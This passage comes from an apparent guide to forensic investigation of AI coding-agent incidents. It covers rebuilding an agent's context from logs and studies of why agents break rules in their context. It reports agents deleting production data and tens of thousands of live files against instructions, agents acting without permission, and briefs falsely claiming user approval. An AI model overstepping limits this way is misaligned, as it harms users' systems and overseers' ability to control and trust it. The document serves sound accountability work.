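Press reports can add a motive that the first-hand accounts don't contain. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* says the agent followed the state file and destroyed everything in order to set it up correctly afterwards. In that version, the agent knew what it was deleting. Grigorev's own accounts describe an agent looking for a quicker way to remove the duplicates, which implies nearly the opposite about what it knew.

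Amazon restored the database about 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since been deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, so the details come from press reports. When Antipov (2026) covered the case on 26 September in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

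The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was told to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

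According to Antipov, who gives the fullest account of what happened next, the agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another. By the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and erased the live project's files on the other side, instead of deleting the junctions themselves.

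The script's log allows an unusually exact comparison of expected and actual effects. It records 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. An agent that took the junctions for ordinary folders would have expected to delete only files inside the mirror, not the other 48,218.

So the instruction to leave the originals alone may well have been in the context, and the agent may have thought it was obeying. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports as fact that the agent failed to recognise the junctions. That is the most likely explanation, but the deletions alone don't prove it, because an agent that knew about the junctions but handled them carelessly would have left the same log.

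Tool output could help decide between these. Some Windows commands label junctions in a folder listing, while others show them much like ordinary folders, so an investigator would check how the agent had listed the mirror before it wrote the script. The investigator would also check the older script. If that script created the junctions, and the agent had read that part of it, then the agent had been shown what they were. The agent might also have learned about them during one of the ten earlier jobs and lost the information when the harness cleared old tool results.

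All the damage happened within one step. The model wrote the script, the harness ran it, and the model saw nothing more until the script had finished. The agent could not have noticed the mistake during those 103 seconds, so only the context from before the script ran is evidence of what it knew. Its later message to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" (translated from the Russian report), shows only what it had learned from the result.

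The deletion reached the folder where Git, the version-control program, stores its history. According to InternetUA, Git's index of files survived but the files' stored contents didn't, so Git could still list the names of thousands of files it could no longer restore. An agent that checked the damage by listing those names could have wrongly reported that the files were safe.

### Briefs and reports between agents

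Some of what an agent knows comes from other agents. In Claude Code, the main agent can write a brief for a subagent, which does the job in a separate context window and returns a summary. According to Anthropic, the main agent receives only that summary and a small amount of metadata. This keeps long files out of the main agent's context, along with any details in them that the subagent left out of its summary.

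A main agent can leave a rule out of the brief it writes for a subagent. Suppose Maya's freeze is still in the main agent's context, word for word, when it writes this brief at 14:40: "Find database tables with 'old' in the name that no code uses, and remove them." The subagent never receives the freeze, and it drops the table at 15:02. If the investigator rebuilds only the main agent's context, that agent seems to have defied the freeze, and if they rebuild only the subagent's, no one seems to have known about it. The main agent knew about the freeze but didn't pass it on, so the step to examine is the one at which it wrote the brief.

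A subagent can leave a warning out of its report. This time the main agent asks only for a list. The subagent reads the code, finds a comment that billing depends on "orders_old", and reports twelve tables "with no active references in the application". That might be accurate, if billing is a separate program, but the main agent then drops all twelve tables without having seen the comment.

A brief can also include claims that don't appear in the conversation with the user. If the main agent writes "the user has approved this", the subagent usually can't check, because it can't see that conversation. The investigator should compare every claim of permission in a brief with what the user wrote.

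A brief is a short text that a model writes from a longer history, so experiments on summaries give some idea of the risk. Chen found that summaries kept far fewer rules as they got shorter, and a brief is often only a few sentences long. But a brief describes one job, not the state of the whole session. That could increase the loss, because the model has less reason to mention a general rule, or reduce it, because a rule that bears directly on the job is easier to notice. The rates for summaries therefore shouldn't be applied to briefs without adjustment.

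A rule in a memory file may also reach the subagent directly, if the harness loads the file into the subagent's context. Whether it does depends on the harness and on how the user has set up the subagent. In Claude Code, a subagent can also keep its own memory notes. The investigator should therefore treat each subagent as a separate agent with its own list of loaded files.

For each handover, the record should contain the main agent's context when it wrote the brief, the brief itself, the subagent's full transcript, and the report as the main agent received it. Claude Code fires events when a subagent starts and finishes, so a hook can log both times. If only the main session's transcript survives, it will normally contain the brief and the report, so the investigator can check whether the brief mentioned the freeze. It won't show what the subagent read, so any warning that the subagent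 saw but left out of its report will be missing.

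## Rebuilding the model's input from surviving records

An investigator who has listed the instructions in force still needs the text of the context at the step that did the damage. Neither Claude Code nor OpenClaw saves that text by default. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, catalogued the files that OpenClaw leaves on a computer and found no stored copy of the context. Investigators therefore usually have to rebuild it, in this order:

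1. Find the exact step that caused the harm.
2. Look for a stored copy of the request that the harness sent to the model at that step.
3. If there is none, rebuild the context from the transcript, the harness version and settings, the memory files as they stood at the time, and the compaction events.
4. Check the result against token counts and other records.
5. Search it for each instruction in force, in its own words or in paraphrase.

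### Finding the harmful step

The harmful step is the call to the model whose reply requested the damaging action. Harnesses usually give each tool call an identifier and repeat it on the result, so an investigator can start from the damaging command and work back to the reply that requested it. The reconstructed input should include only text sent before that reply, which excludes the command's output and any later apology.

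The call may be in a subagent's file, because Claude Code writes one transcript for each session and a separate one for each subagent. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that a scan of one machine for transcripts over 50 kB found seven from sessions and 78 from subagents. Someone who opens only the main session's file could miss the step.

A harness may also retry a request, for example after a network failure, and change some of the request's settings between attempts. The investigator needs the record of the attempt that produced the harmful reply.

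### What each record shows and omits

The best evidence is usually the record closest to what the harness sent:

| Record, best first | What it shows | What it typically omits |
|---|---|---|
| Stored request body | The text the harness sent at one step | Text the provider added; in some copies, earlier reasoning and anything past a size limit |
| Harness transcript | What the user, the model and the tools produced, in order | The system prompt, the tool descriptions, and which messages each request still contained |
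| Server-side conversation state | What the provider is holding for the next request | Anything inside an encrypted item; all of it, once the provider deletes it |
| Screen recording | What the user typed and saw, and when | Memory files, hidden reminders and most tool output |
| User's recollection | What the user meant | Exact wording and times, and whether the message reached the model |

Server-side state ranks below the transcript, even though it is in one sense closer to the model, because investigators often can't read it and it may have changed or expired by the time they ask for it.

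Claude Code can store request bodies if someone turns the feature on beforehand. One of the two modes described in Anthropic's *monitoring usage* writes the request to the log, but cuts it at 60 KB by default and removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. At roughly four characters per token, 60 KB is about 15,000 tokens, so the logged copy of a 182,000-token request would contain less than a tenth of it. If the freeze is missing from that copy, it may have been in the part that was cut off. Claude Code marks shortened requests in the log.

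The other mode saves each request in full to its own file. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code has also indexed these files, so an investigator can trace a message in the transcript to the request that produced it.

Copies of the model's input sometimes exist outside the harness. *FALC* (2026), an inventory of the traces that AI systems leave behind, lists traffic between client and server. That traffic is normally encrypted, but many companies route it through a gateway that decrypts and logs it, so it is worth asking whoever runs the network for the logs.

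Screen recordings and recollections are still useful for questions the other records can't answer. A recording can show that Maya typed her order at 09:00 and dragged it up the queue at 09:02. Only Maya can explain what she meant by "code freeze", although an explanation she gives after the damage is weaker evidence than a message she wrote before it.

### Why a transcript can mislead

Suppose an investigator opens the session file on Friday, searches for "freeze" and finds Maya's order, time-stamped 09:00. The entry shows that someone sent the order and the harness stored it, but not that the order was still in the context at 15:02.

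*claude code session continuation* (Claude, 2026) explains how this happens in Claude Code. (Anthropic's model wrote the post for a programmer who was building a tool to turn sessions into a journal.) When the harness compacts the history, it adds a boundary record to the file. This record includes the token count just before compaction (167,219 in the post's example) and whether the compaction was automatic. The next record contains the summary, labeled as machine-written. The older messages stay in the file above the boundary, but the model no longer receives them.

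The post recommends skipping the summaries and keeping every real message, which is the right way to produce a readable journal. An investigator instead has to find the last boundary before the harmful step, leave out the messages above it, and keep the summary. One of the sessions the programmer examined lasted 21 hours and had five boundaries, so an instruction from the first hour could have reached the end only if it was carried through all five summaries.

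When a user returns to a conversation, Claude Code sometimes continues it in a new file. The new file starts with records copied from the old one, beginning at a compaction boundary. If Maya had closed her laptop at lunch, her original order might be only in the morning's file. Of the programmer's 825 session files, 62 were continuations of this kind.

Anthropic warns against relying on the format, which can change with any release, so the investigator should check these details against the version in use at the time. Apache SkyWalking, an unrelated software project, lists the same summary record and separate files for subagents in its *Claude Code Glossary*.

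The model's context may also have included instructions that are missing from the transcript, because the harness loaded them from a memory file or inserted them as reminders.

### Putting the context together

Suppose that Claude Code compacted Maya's session at 13:00 and that the agent dropped the table at 15:02. Without a stored request, the investigator needs to assemble:

- the system prompt and tool descriptions for that version of the harness
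- the memory files as they stood at 13:00, plus any that loaded later
- the summary from 13:00, and any files the harness restored with it
- every message, tool call and tool result between 13:00 and the harmful reply
- any reminders the harness inserted along the way

The investigator then removes whatever the harness would have removed, such as tool results old enough for clearing.

The order of the parts depends on the harness. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, when Codex compacts on the user's own computer, it puts the summary last in the shortened history, after the user messages it keeps. If the harness is open source, running the same version of its code on copies of the files is safer than arranging the parts by hand.

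Settings and files may have changed since the incident. OpenClaw keeps backups of its configuration, each with the time of its last change, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest using the most recent one from before the incident. They also recover old versions of memory files from the transcript, which records the content whenever the agent reads, writes or edits a file with its tools. This method misses changes made outside the agent, for example in the user's text editor.

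OpenClaw sometimes also saves a report on its system prompt, listing the workspace files it inserted and how many characters of each. These counts can help show which version of a file the model received. For example, if the file has 1,960 characters with the freeze and 1,910 without it, and the report lists 1,910, the model probably received the version without the freeze. But Gruber and Hilgert found that the report isn't always there, and it may describe a request made after the harmful one.

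### The token check

Providers report how many tokens each request contained, and harnesses often log the figure. This gives an independent check on a rebuilt context.

Take an invented session, separate from Maya's. The input falls from 182,000 tokens at call 212 to 24,000 at call 213, so the harness must have removed history between the two calls. The investigator knows the size of most of what remained:

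| Part of the context at call 213 | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 14,000 |
| A file that the harness reloaded | 2,000 |
| Recent turns | 3,000 |
| Left over for the summary | 5,000 |
| Total | 24,000 |

The investigator then counts the tokens in the stored summary. If it has about 5,000, the reconstruction fits. If it has only 3,000, the context contained another 2,000 tokens that the investigator hasn't found, perhaps a second file or skill instructions. If it has 9,000, something in the reconstruction wasn't in the real request, or the harness sent a shorter version of the summary.

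Cached tokens can make these figures misleading. In Claude Code's logs, the field called "input tokens" leaves out any text that the provider read from its cache or wrote to it, so the investigator has to add three numbers:

| | Call 212 | Call 213 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 500 | 1,000 |
| Read from cache | 179,500 | 14,000 |
| Written to cache | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 182,000 | 24,000 |

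Anyone who looked only at the top row would think the context had grown. Other providers may already include cached tokens in their input figure, so adding them would count them twice.

The cache figures are also evidence of what the input contained, because a provider can reuse only the unchanged beginning of a request. At call 212, the provider reused 179,500 tokens, so if the user's freeze was about 20,000 tokens into the request at call 211, it was almost certainly still there at call 212. At call 213, the provider reused only 14,000 tokens, the size of the system prompt and tool descriptions, which suggests that everything after them was new.

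Before comparing two calls, the investigator should check that the same agent made both. Harnesses send small requests themselves, and a subagent starts with a short context, so either could look like a sudden loss of history. Claude Code's logs name the part of the program that sent each request and identify the request that asked for the summary. A stored copy of that request shows the summary prompt and the history the model was summarising.

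An approximate token count can reveal a missing file but is too imprecise to reveal a missing rule. Maya's freeze might take up 40 tokens, while a 2% error in a count of 24,000 is 480 tokens. Errors of that size are common, because investigators often estimate tokens from the number of characters, and Anthropic describes the before-and-after counts in its compaction log as approximate. An exact count could reveal the missing rule, but the investigator would need the exact text of every other part of the request, which is rarely available.

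### Other checks

A rebuilt context should contain the specific details the agent relied on. If the agent used an exact table name, password or file path that appears nowhere in the reconstruction, the reconstruction is incomplete. If the agent wrote "waiting for Monday" at 14:50 and nothing in the rebuilt context mentions Monday, the investigator should look for another source before concluding that the freeze was gone from the agent's context.

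An investigator can also compare two records of the same event. OpenClaw's logs and transcripts both record tool calls, with matching identifiers. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a call found in the log but not in the transcript may mean that someone altered the session file.

### Searching for each instruction

The search starts with the instruction's own words and obvious variants, such as "freeze", "frozen" and "until Monday". It should cover the whole context, including tool results and the arguments of old tool calls. Session files often store line breaks and quotation marks as escape codes, so a search for a long phrase can fail even when the phrase is there.

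Then someone has to read the context for paraphrases. A useful test is whether a person who had read only this text would know that the action was forbidden. "Production is locked until Monday" passes, but "Maya is careful with production" fails because it sets no limit. "Code freeze until Monday" is harder to judge because it leaves unclear whether dropping a table counts. The incident report should quote it in full and explain the doubt.

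The investigator should also note anything in the context that appears to cancel the instruction, such as the agent's own remark that the freeze seems to be over, because such text may have influenced the model.

A language model can help with long contexts, but its answers need checking. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to reconstruct where agents in a simulated bank had obtained their information. For each of 64 saved actions, the models received a log of tool calls and the agent's explanation, which cited its sources by labels such as "in-3". In one version of the test, the researchers withheld the table that matched labels to records.

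One of the models, Sonnet, found every place where the relevant value appeared. But in 28 cases, identifying the record the agent had cited required the missing table, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet named a source in 26 of those cases, and 22 of these guesses matched the full record. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

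A model asked whether the freeze was in the context could also guess correctly from how such events usually unfold. Its answer is useful only if it points to a passage that the investigator can confirm was part of the request.

### What may be unrecoverable

OpenAI's encrypted compaction items are probably the hardest obstacle, since investigators can't read them. The other surviving records depend on which of OpenAI's two methods the developer used to continue the conversation. Developers who send the full list of messages with each request have their own copies. Those who send only the new message and the previous response's identifier may have little else in their request logs.

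An investigator can send the encrypted item back and ask the model what limits the user had set. A question that mentions the freeze would supply the answer, so the wording has to be neutral. Even then, the model may leave out something the item contains.

An undisclosed system prompt can't contain the order Maya typed at nine o'clock, because the harness's maker wrote the prompt before the session. It could still contain a standing instruction that affected the outcome, such as one to work without asking for confirmation. Reminders that the harness inserted but never logged are a bigger problem than the undisclosed prompt, because some of them repeat text from the session.

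Hidden reasoning leaves a gap in the record of the model's context as well as in the evidence about its motives. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, and that the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted version. If the harness sends the encrypted version back at later steps, the model may be working from a restatement of the freeze that investigators cannot read.

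Logs can also disappear before anyone looks at them. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Restarting the agent on Monday to investigate a failure on Thursday could therefore destroy Thursday's logs, so the investigator should copy the whole folder before restarting. The list of subagent runs can disappear within about an hour. Deleted sessions are easier to recover because OpenClaw renames the transcript and leaves it on the disk.

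### The minimum records to keep

A company can avoid most of these gaps by preparing before anything goes wrong. At a minimum, it should keep the complete message history and snapshots of the files the agent could read, including memory files. The history is needed to rebuild the input at all, and the snapshots show which version of a file the model received. Databases and websites that change by the minute are hard to snapshot, so the history should include the full result of every query.

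Storing every request is better still, because it makes most of the reconstruction unnecessary. It takes more space than keeping the history alone, since each request repeats nearly everything in the one before. A session of 200 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens would produce about 80 MB of text, although it would compress well. The privacy risk may be harder to accept, because the files would contain every password, customer record and private message the agent read, and the company would have to protect them accordingly.

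### Methods from research

In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct contexts from an agent's past runs to find where the harness handled information badly. Their system, ContextEvo, then changes the harness. It works in two stages before it assigns any cause.

In the first stage, a program reads the stored requests and skips those that give the model no tools, since these aren't the agent's own decisions. It divides the run wherever the context shrank and at the first file edit, or after 25 calls if neither has happened. For each part, it counts events such as compactions, very long tool outputs, repeated commands and repeated file reads. Rereading a file may mean that the agent had lost what it learned the first time.

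In the second stage, a model reads the whole run in pages of up to 90,000 characters, keeping running notes of at most 3,000 characters. It rebuilds the context at the steps where a decision mattered, then describes any failure as one of four kinds: the information was missing, degraded, buried among other text, or polluted by something misleading. The information about Maya's freeze would be missing if a summary omitted it, degraded if the summary reduced it to "be careful", buried if it sat among 150,000 tokens of logs, and polluted if the context also contained a false note that the freeze was over.

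On 46 long tasks in a computer terminal, the agent's average score was 41.7% with the original harness and 44.8% after ContextEvo changed it. Without the page-by-page review, the score fell to 32.6%. The review therefore seems to find real problems, although a better score doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was right. The method also starts from stored requests, which most incident investigators don't have. The running notes are a summary too, so the reviewing model could lose a short rule just as the agent did.

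Provenance research offers a way to label the steps of a reconstruction. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name that turns an ordinary log into a graph linking each tool call to the earlier results it used. The prototype draws a firm link when a later call contains an exact identifier from an earlier result, such as a file name. It records a possible link when two texts share only a value or a topic, and it keeps any changes suggested by a language model separate from both kinds of link.

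An incident report can use the same labels. "The agent got the name orders_old from the code comment at step 88" is a firm link if the name appeared nowhere else, while "The agent was following the wiki's clean-up guide" is usually only a possible one. But a link in the log doesn't show that the earlier text was still in the context, because the name could have reached the later step through a summary.

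Nobody yet knows how accurate such graphs are. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links in ten logs by hand, but so far they describe their results only as promising. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions.

### Three verdicts

For each instruction in force, the investigator should reach one of three verdicts about the harmful step.

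An instruction is **shown visible** if the investigator can quote a passage that carries its content and show that the passage was in the context. A stored request containing the passage is enough. A stored summary containing it is also enough if the records show that the harness was still sending that summary at the harmful step.

**Shown absent** requires much more, because a single overlooked sentence would overturn it. The investigator must have read every part of the context that could have carried the instruction and found it in none of them. A complete stored request can meet this standard, but a rebuilt context can meet it only if the investigator also knows, from the harness's code or reliable documentation, what else the harness inserts. The token check can't rule out an extra 40-token reminder. The investigator also can't reach this verdict if an unreadable part, such as encrypted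 reasoning from after nine o'clock, could have contained the instruction.

**Undetermined** covers everything else. Yun and colleagues count it as correct when the evidence doesn't support a definite answer, and writers of incident reports should do the same.

For Maya's freeze, the verdicts might come out like this:

| Evidence about the context at 15:02 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The stored request contains her sentence | Shown visible |
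| There is no stored request, but the 13:00 summary says "no production changes before Monday" and the harness removed nothing afterwards | Shown visible |
| The complete stored request doesn't mention a freeze in any form, and has no unreadable parts | Shown absent |
| The transcript has her 09:00 message, and a compaction record at 13:00 without its summary | Undetermined |
| OpenAI's service compacted the session, and the developer dropped everything before the encrypted item | Undetermined |
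| The agent said afterwards that it remembered the freeze | Undetermined |

If the verdict is undetermined, the investigator should note which missing record would have settled it. The investigator can add an estimate based on how often summaries lose rules of that kind, but a figure such as 73% describes similar cases and shouldn't change the verdict in this one.

None of the verdicts establishes why the agent acted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises blaming the context for a failure only when the saved record supports it, and notes that a task can fail after compaction for unrelated reasons.

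## Why an agent can break a rule that is in its context

Suppose a stored request shows that Maya's freeze was in the context, word for word, when the agent dropped the table. It would be natural to conclude that the agent defied her. But an agent can break a visible rule for several other reasons, and each tends to leave something different in its output or reasoning:

| Possible cause | What the output or reasoning might contain |
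|---|---|
| The rule is far back in a long context | No mention of the freeze since the morning |
| Many other instructions compete with it | Most instructions followed and a few broken, with no obvious pattern |
| Recent text makes the forbidden action look like the next step | A plan, ticket or comment shortly before the deletion that calls for it, and reasoning only about how to carry it out |
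| The agent judges that the rule doesn't cover the action | An argument about scope, such as "this changes data, not code" |
| The agent misreads the facts | A false statement about the target, such as "I'm on the test copy" |
| The agent recognises the rule and overrides it | An acknowledgement followed by a reason to go ahead, such as "the freeze is still on, but this is blocking the job" |

The first three causes are hard to tell apart because in each, the agent may never mention the freeze. Causes can also combine, for example when the rule is hours old and the agent has just read in a comment that the table is safe to drop.

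### How attention works

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and it draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The model gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current position, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all tokens *k*)

The model then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel in each layer.

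Because the weights add up to one, every extra token leaves less for the others. If all the other tokens score zero, a single token needs a score of about 7.6 to get half the weight among 2,000 others, and about 11.9 among 150,000. Training teaches models to give relevant text high scores, so a rule in a long context doesn't necessarily get little weight. But the freeze may not score highly while the model is writing a delete command, especially if the freeze mentions "production" and the command mentions only "main-2".

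A token can also get plenty of weight without changing the outcome. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens inside a model when an instruction forbids it to use a particular word. In 39.9% of the failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than ten percentage points, but later layers pushed it up more strongly. In just over a quarter of the failures, naming the forbidden word made it more likely. Avoiding one word is a much simpler task than respecting a freeze, but a freeze instruction could likewise make the deletion less likely without preventing it.

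### Distance and length

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models from six families retrieved facts best from the beginning or end of a text and worst from the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong et al., 2025) tested 18 models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found none that retrieved information reliably across its whole advertised context window. Eliav summarises both of these early findings in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026).

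More recent models do better. Eliav asked five of them about single facts in an invented encyclopedia, and all five were almost perfect up to 64,000 tokens. Eliav tested two of them on the longest version, of up to 512,000 tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered at least 93% of those questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% correctly, depending on the text's formatting. Some of Sonnet's failures were refusals to answer.

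These questions name the thing they ask about, which makes it easier to find. Nobody asks the agent about the freeze at 15:02, so it has to apply the rule to a command that doesn't mention the freeze. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats recalling a constraint and enforcing it as separate abilities, and points out that a model can do the first correctly and still not do the second.

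*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep applying a rule during a long conversation. A simulated user gave a rule about style or format in the first of 50 turns, and a judge model checked every reply. Across 11 models, accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%. When the user added more rules, up to three in total, the average fall was 63%. Some of the decline may come from lost text. The researchers used a sliding window when a conversation outgrew a model's context, so the first message, which contained the rule, may no longer have been visible.

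A better model may still break a rule given early in a long session. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes robot sessions of hundreds of steps, with the safety rule near the start and tens of thousands of tokens after it. The researchers found that a stronger model was still at risk, so their system checks each movement with tools that don't depend on the conversation.

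### Do prohibitions fade faster?

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) reports that as a conversation grows, models become less likely to follow instructions not to do something but keep following instructions to do something. In 4,416 trials, 12 models debugged a simulated web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required every reply to include something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At some turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. Gamage added 20 tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, to some trials to test whether extra text reduced compliance.

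The main result comes from Mistral Large 3. Without the extra text, it followed these four rules at the following rates:

| Turn of the report | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

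The first two rows differ sharply, but there is little evidence for the general claim because Gamage has separate results for each rule from only four models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as the conversation grew, and its compliance with the ban on them fell from 60% to 10%. Nemotron's compliance went up and down without a clear trend, and Gemma 4 broke the rule only twice in 363 trials. In all four models, compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" stayed at 87% or better throughout. Qwen did badly on one of the positive rules, ending its report with a required tag less than half the time at every length. The results may therefore reflect the habits of particular models as much as any difference between "do" and "don't". Models tend to use bullet points, and incident reports usually have them.

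Gamage suggests that attention to the rules declines as text accumulates, but this remains a hypothesis because commercial services don't reveal attention weights. The model could also be imitating its earlier replies. If it uses a bullet point at turn 10, that bad example is still in the context at turn 16. Replies that include the incident number would likewise give it good examples to follow. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations. An investigator should look for the agent's first small breach of a rule, since it may have made later ones more likely.

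All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as a ban on bullet points, but didn't test a rule about passwords.

### Many requirements at once

Eliav also asked the five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of attempts with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model exceeded 2% with 80 rules. This is a harsh measure, because a model with an independent 95% chance of following each rule would follow all 80 in under 2% of attempts. An agent with many rules in its context will very likely break at least one, but it may still be unlikely to break the freeze.

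*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top scores. Half the handbooks had fewer than about 15,000 tokens, far less than these models can take in, so the failures weren't due to a lack of room for the rules in context.

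Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) studied the effect of adding requirements in *Constraint decay*, although their agents received them all at once rather than over a conversation. In each of 80 tasks, an agent builds the same web service from scratch. The lightest version of the task prescribes only the programming framework. The strictest also prescribes the code's organisation, the database and the library that connects to it. The researchers ran seven models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2, in one or both of two harnesses, and scored each service with 291 automatic checks.

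Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the checks on the lightest version. On the strictest version, they scored 30 points lower on average. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 48%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 86% to 46% in the simpler harness.

In this paper, the researchers attributed only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs to a violated constraint and 71% to logic errors, many of them faulty database queries. This doesn't quite support Chen, who cites the paper as evidence that agents increasingly violate constraints. The agents mostly used the required database, but used it badly. A rule can therefore contribute to an incident even when the agent obeys it. For example, if Maya had banned the team's usual migration tool, the agent might have written its own script and made a mistake in it.

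### Recent text and pressure to finish

The last few thousand tokens of a context usually describe the immediate task, and they can make a forbidden action look like the obvious next step. Panavas and colleagues found that agents often followed plausible requests from inside the simulated company even when these conflicted with the handbook. Agents also carried out a required check and then acted against its result, which suggests that having the relevant fact in recent text isn't enough to prevent a violation.

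An agent is under the most pressure to break a rule when it can't find a permitted way to finish. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that agents' tendency to keep working until a task is complete leads them to break rules when the task has no solution. It cites an OpenAI evaluation in which the agent was allowed to share its results only on an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's documentation required participants to submit theirs to a public GitHub repository. The agent couldn't follow both written instructions.

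*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) found something similar with agents that help patients obtain care. Of 921 runs that achieved everything the patient needed, 254 broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a required permission. When the researchers gave two models a route they had already verified, the share of fully successful runs rose from 30% to 91% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. The agents don't receive the benchmark's list of permission rules, so they may have broken some rules because they didn't know them.

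Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares the same rule in a user's message and in a document in the agent's working environment. The violation rate for gpt-oss-120b was 12.9% when the user gave the rule and 64.9% when a document contained it. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate rose from 1.5% to 66.0%. The six most compliant models also broke the rule more often when it was in a document, but only by 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points. If Maya had posted her freeze on the wiki, the agent might have been much more likely to break it, even with the page in its context.

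### Scope, facts and deliberate override

An agent may apply a rule more narrowly than the user meant it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a real incident in which a user wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code" and the agent changed core configuration files, after which the system wouldn't start. The agent may have thought the rule didn't cover configuration files, much as Maya's agent might think its rule doesn't cover a table. Only the agent's reasoning or messages from before the change could show whether it read the rule that way.

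An agent can more easily break a rule that is vague. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared an agent's behaviour in a randomised trial with its system prompt. The agent followed the rules that could be checked by counting, but none of the rules about how to behave. When asked to avoid long responses, it averaged 3.8 sentences per turn. In a second study, which set an explicit limit of two sentences, the average was 2.3. "No changes to production until Monday" is closer to a countable rule than "be careful with production".

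An agent can also understand the rule perfectly but break it because it is wrong about the facts. For example, tool output may lead it to believe it is connected to the test copy. A clearer rule wouldn't prevent this.

The most serious explanation is that the agent deliberately overrode the rule, but ambiguity can lead to the same action. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes how the UK AI Security Institute tries to distinguish the two explanations. The institute varied 12 features of simulated situations in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. If a clarifying instruction stops the bad behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with its operators' goals, broader misalignment is more likely.

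Roughly half the changes in behaviour came from features linked to goals and incentives, and half from others, such as instructions to consult humans. The exact split depends on which features the researchers chose. Even where conflict made bad behaviour more common, they couldn't tell whether the models were pursuing their own goals or whether the conflict had drawn the models' attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

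### Why the short tests found no violations

In Chen's control condition, seven models never broke a rule that was in their context. Each model had only 27 runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 10%, although zero in all 189 runs suggests an average below 2%. The difference from Gamage's results probably has more to do with the tasks:

| | Chen | Gamage |
|---|---|---|
| Rules to follow | One | Eight |
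| Length of context | A few thousand tokens | Up to about 35,000 tokens |
| What tests the rule | A request for exactly what it forbids | A request for a long report |
| Chances to break it | One tool call | Every line of the report |
| Earlier breaches in the context | Unlikely | Possible |

The choice of models doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both included Kimi K2.5. It broke no rules in Chen's 27 runs. In Gamage's trials without extra text, it broke at least one rule in 1 of 30 trials at turn 5 and in 6 of 30 at turn 25.

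Chen's requests also make the rule hard to overlook, since a request to email an outside lawyer obviously matches a ban on emailing outsiders. Maya's freeze is short and clear, like Chen's rules, and dropping a table is a single, conspicuous action. But her agent has done hours of other work since receiving the freeze, and nobody asks for the deletion in words that recall the freeze. Even a recent reminder isn't always enough, since Wang and colleagues saw deletions in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the rule.

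### What "knew" should require

Someone who receives a 124-page handbook has been told every rule in it, but we would need more evidence to say they knew they were breaking a particular rule. The same should apply to an agent. If a rule is in the context, the agent had the information, but there are at least three stricter standards for saying that it knew.

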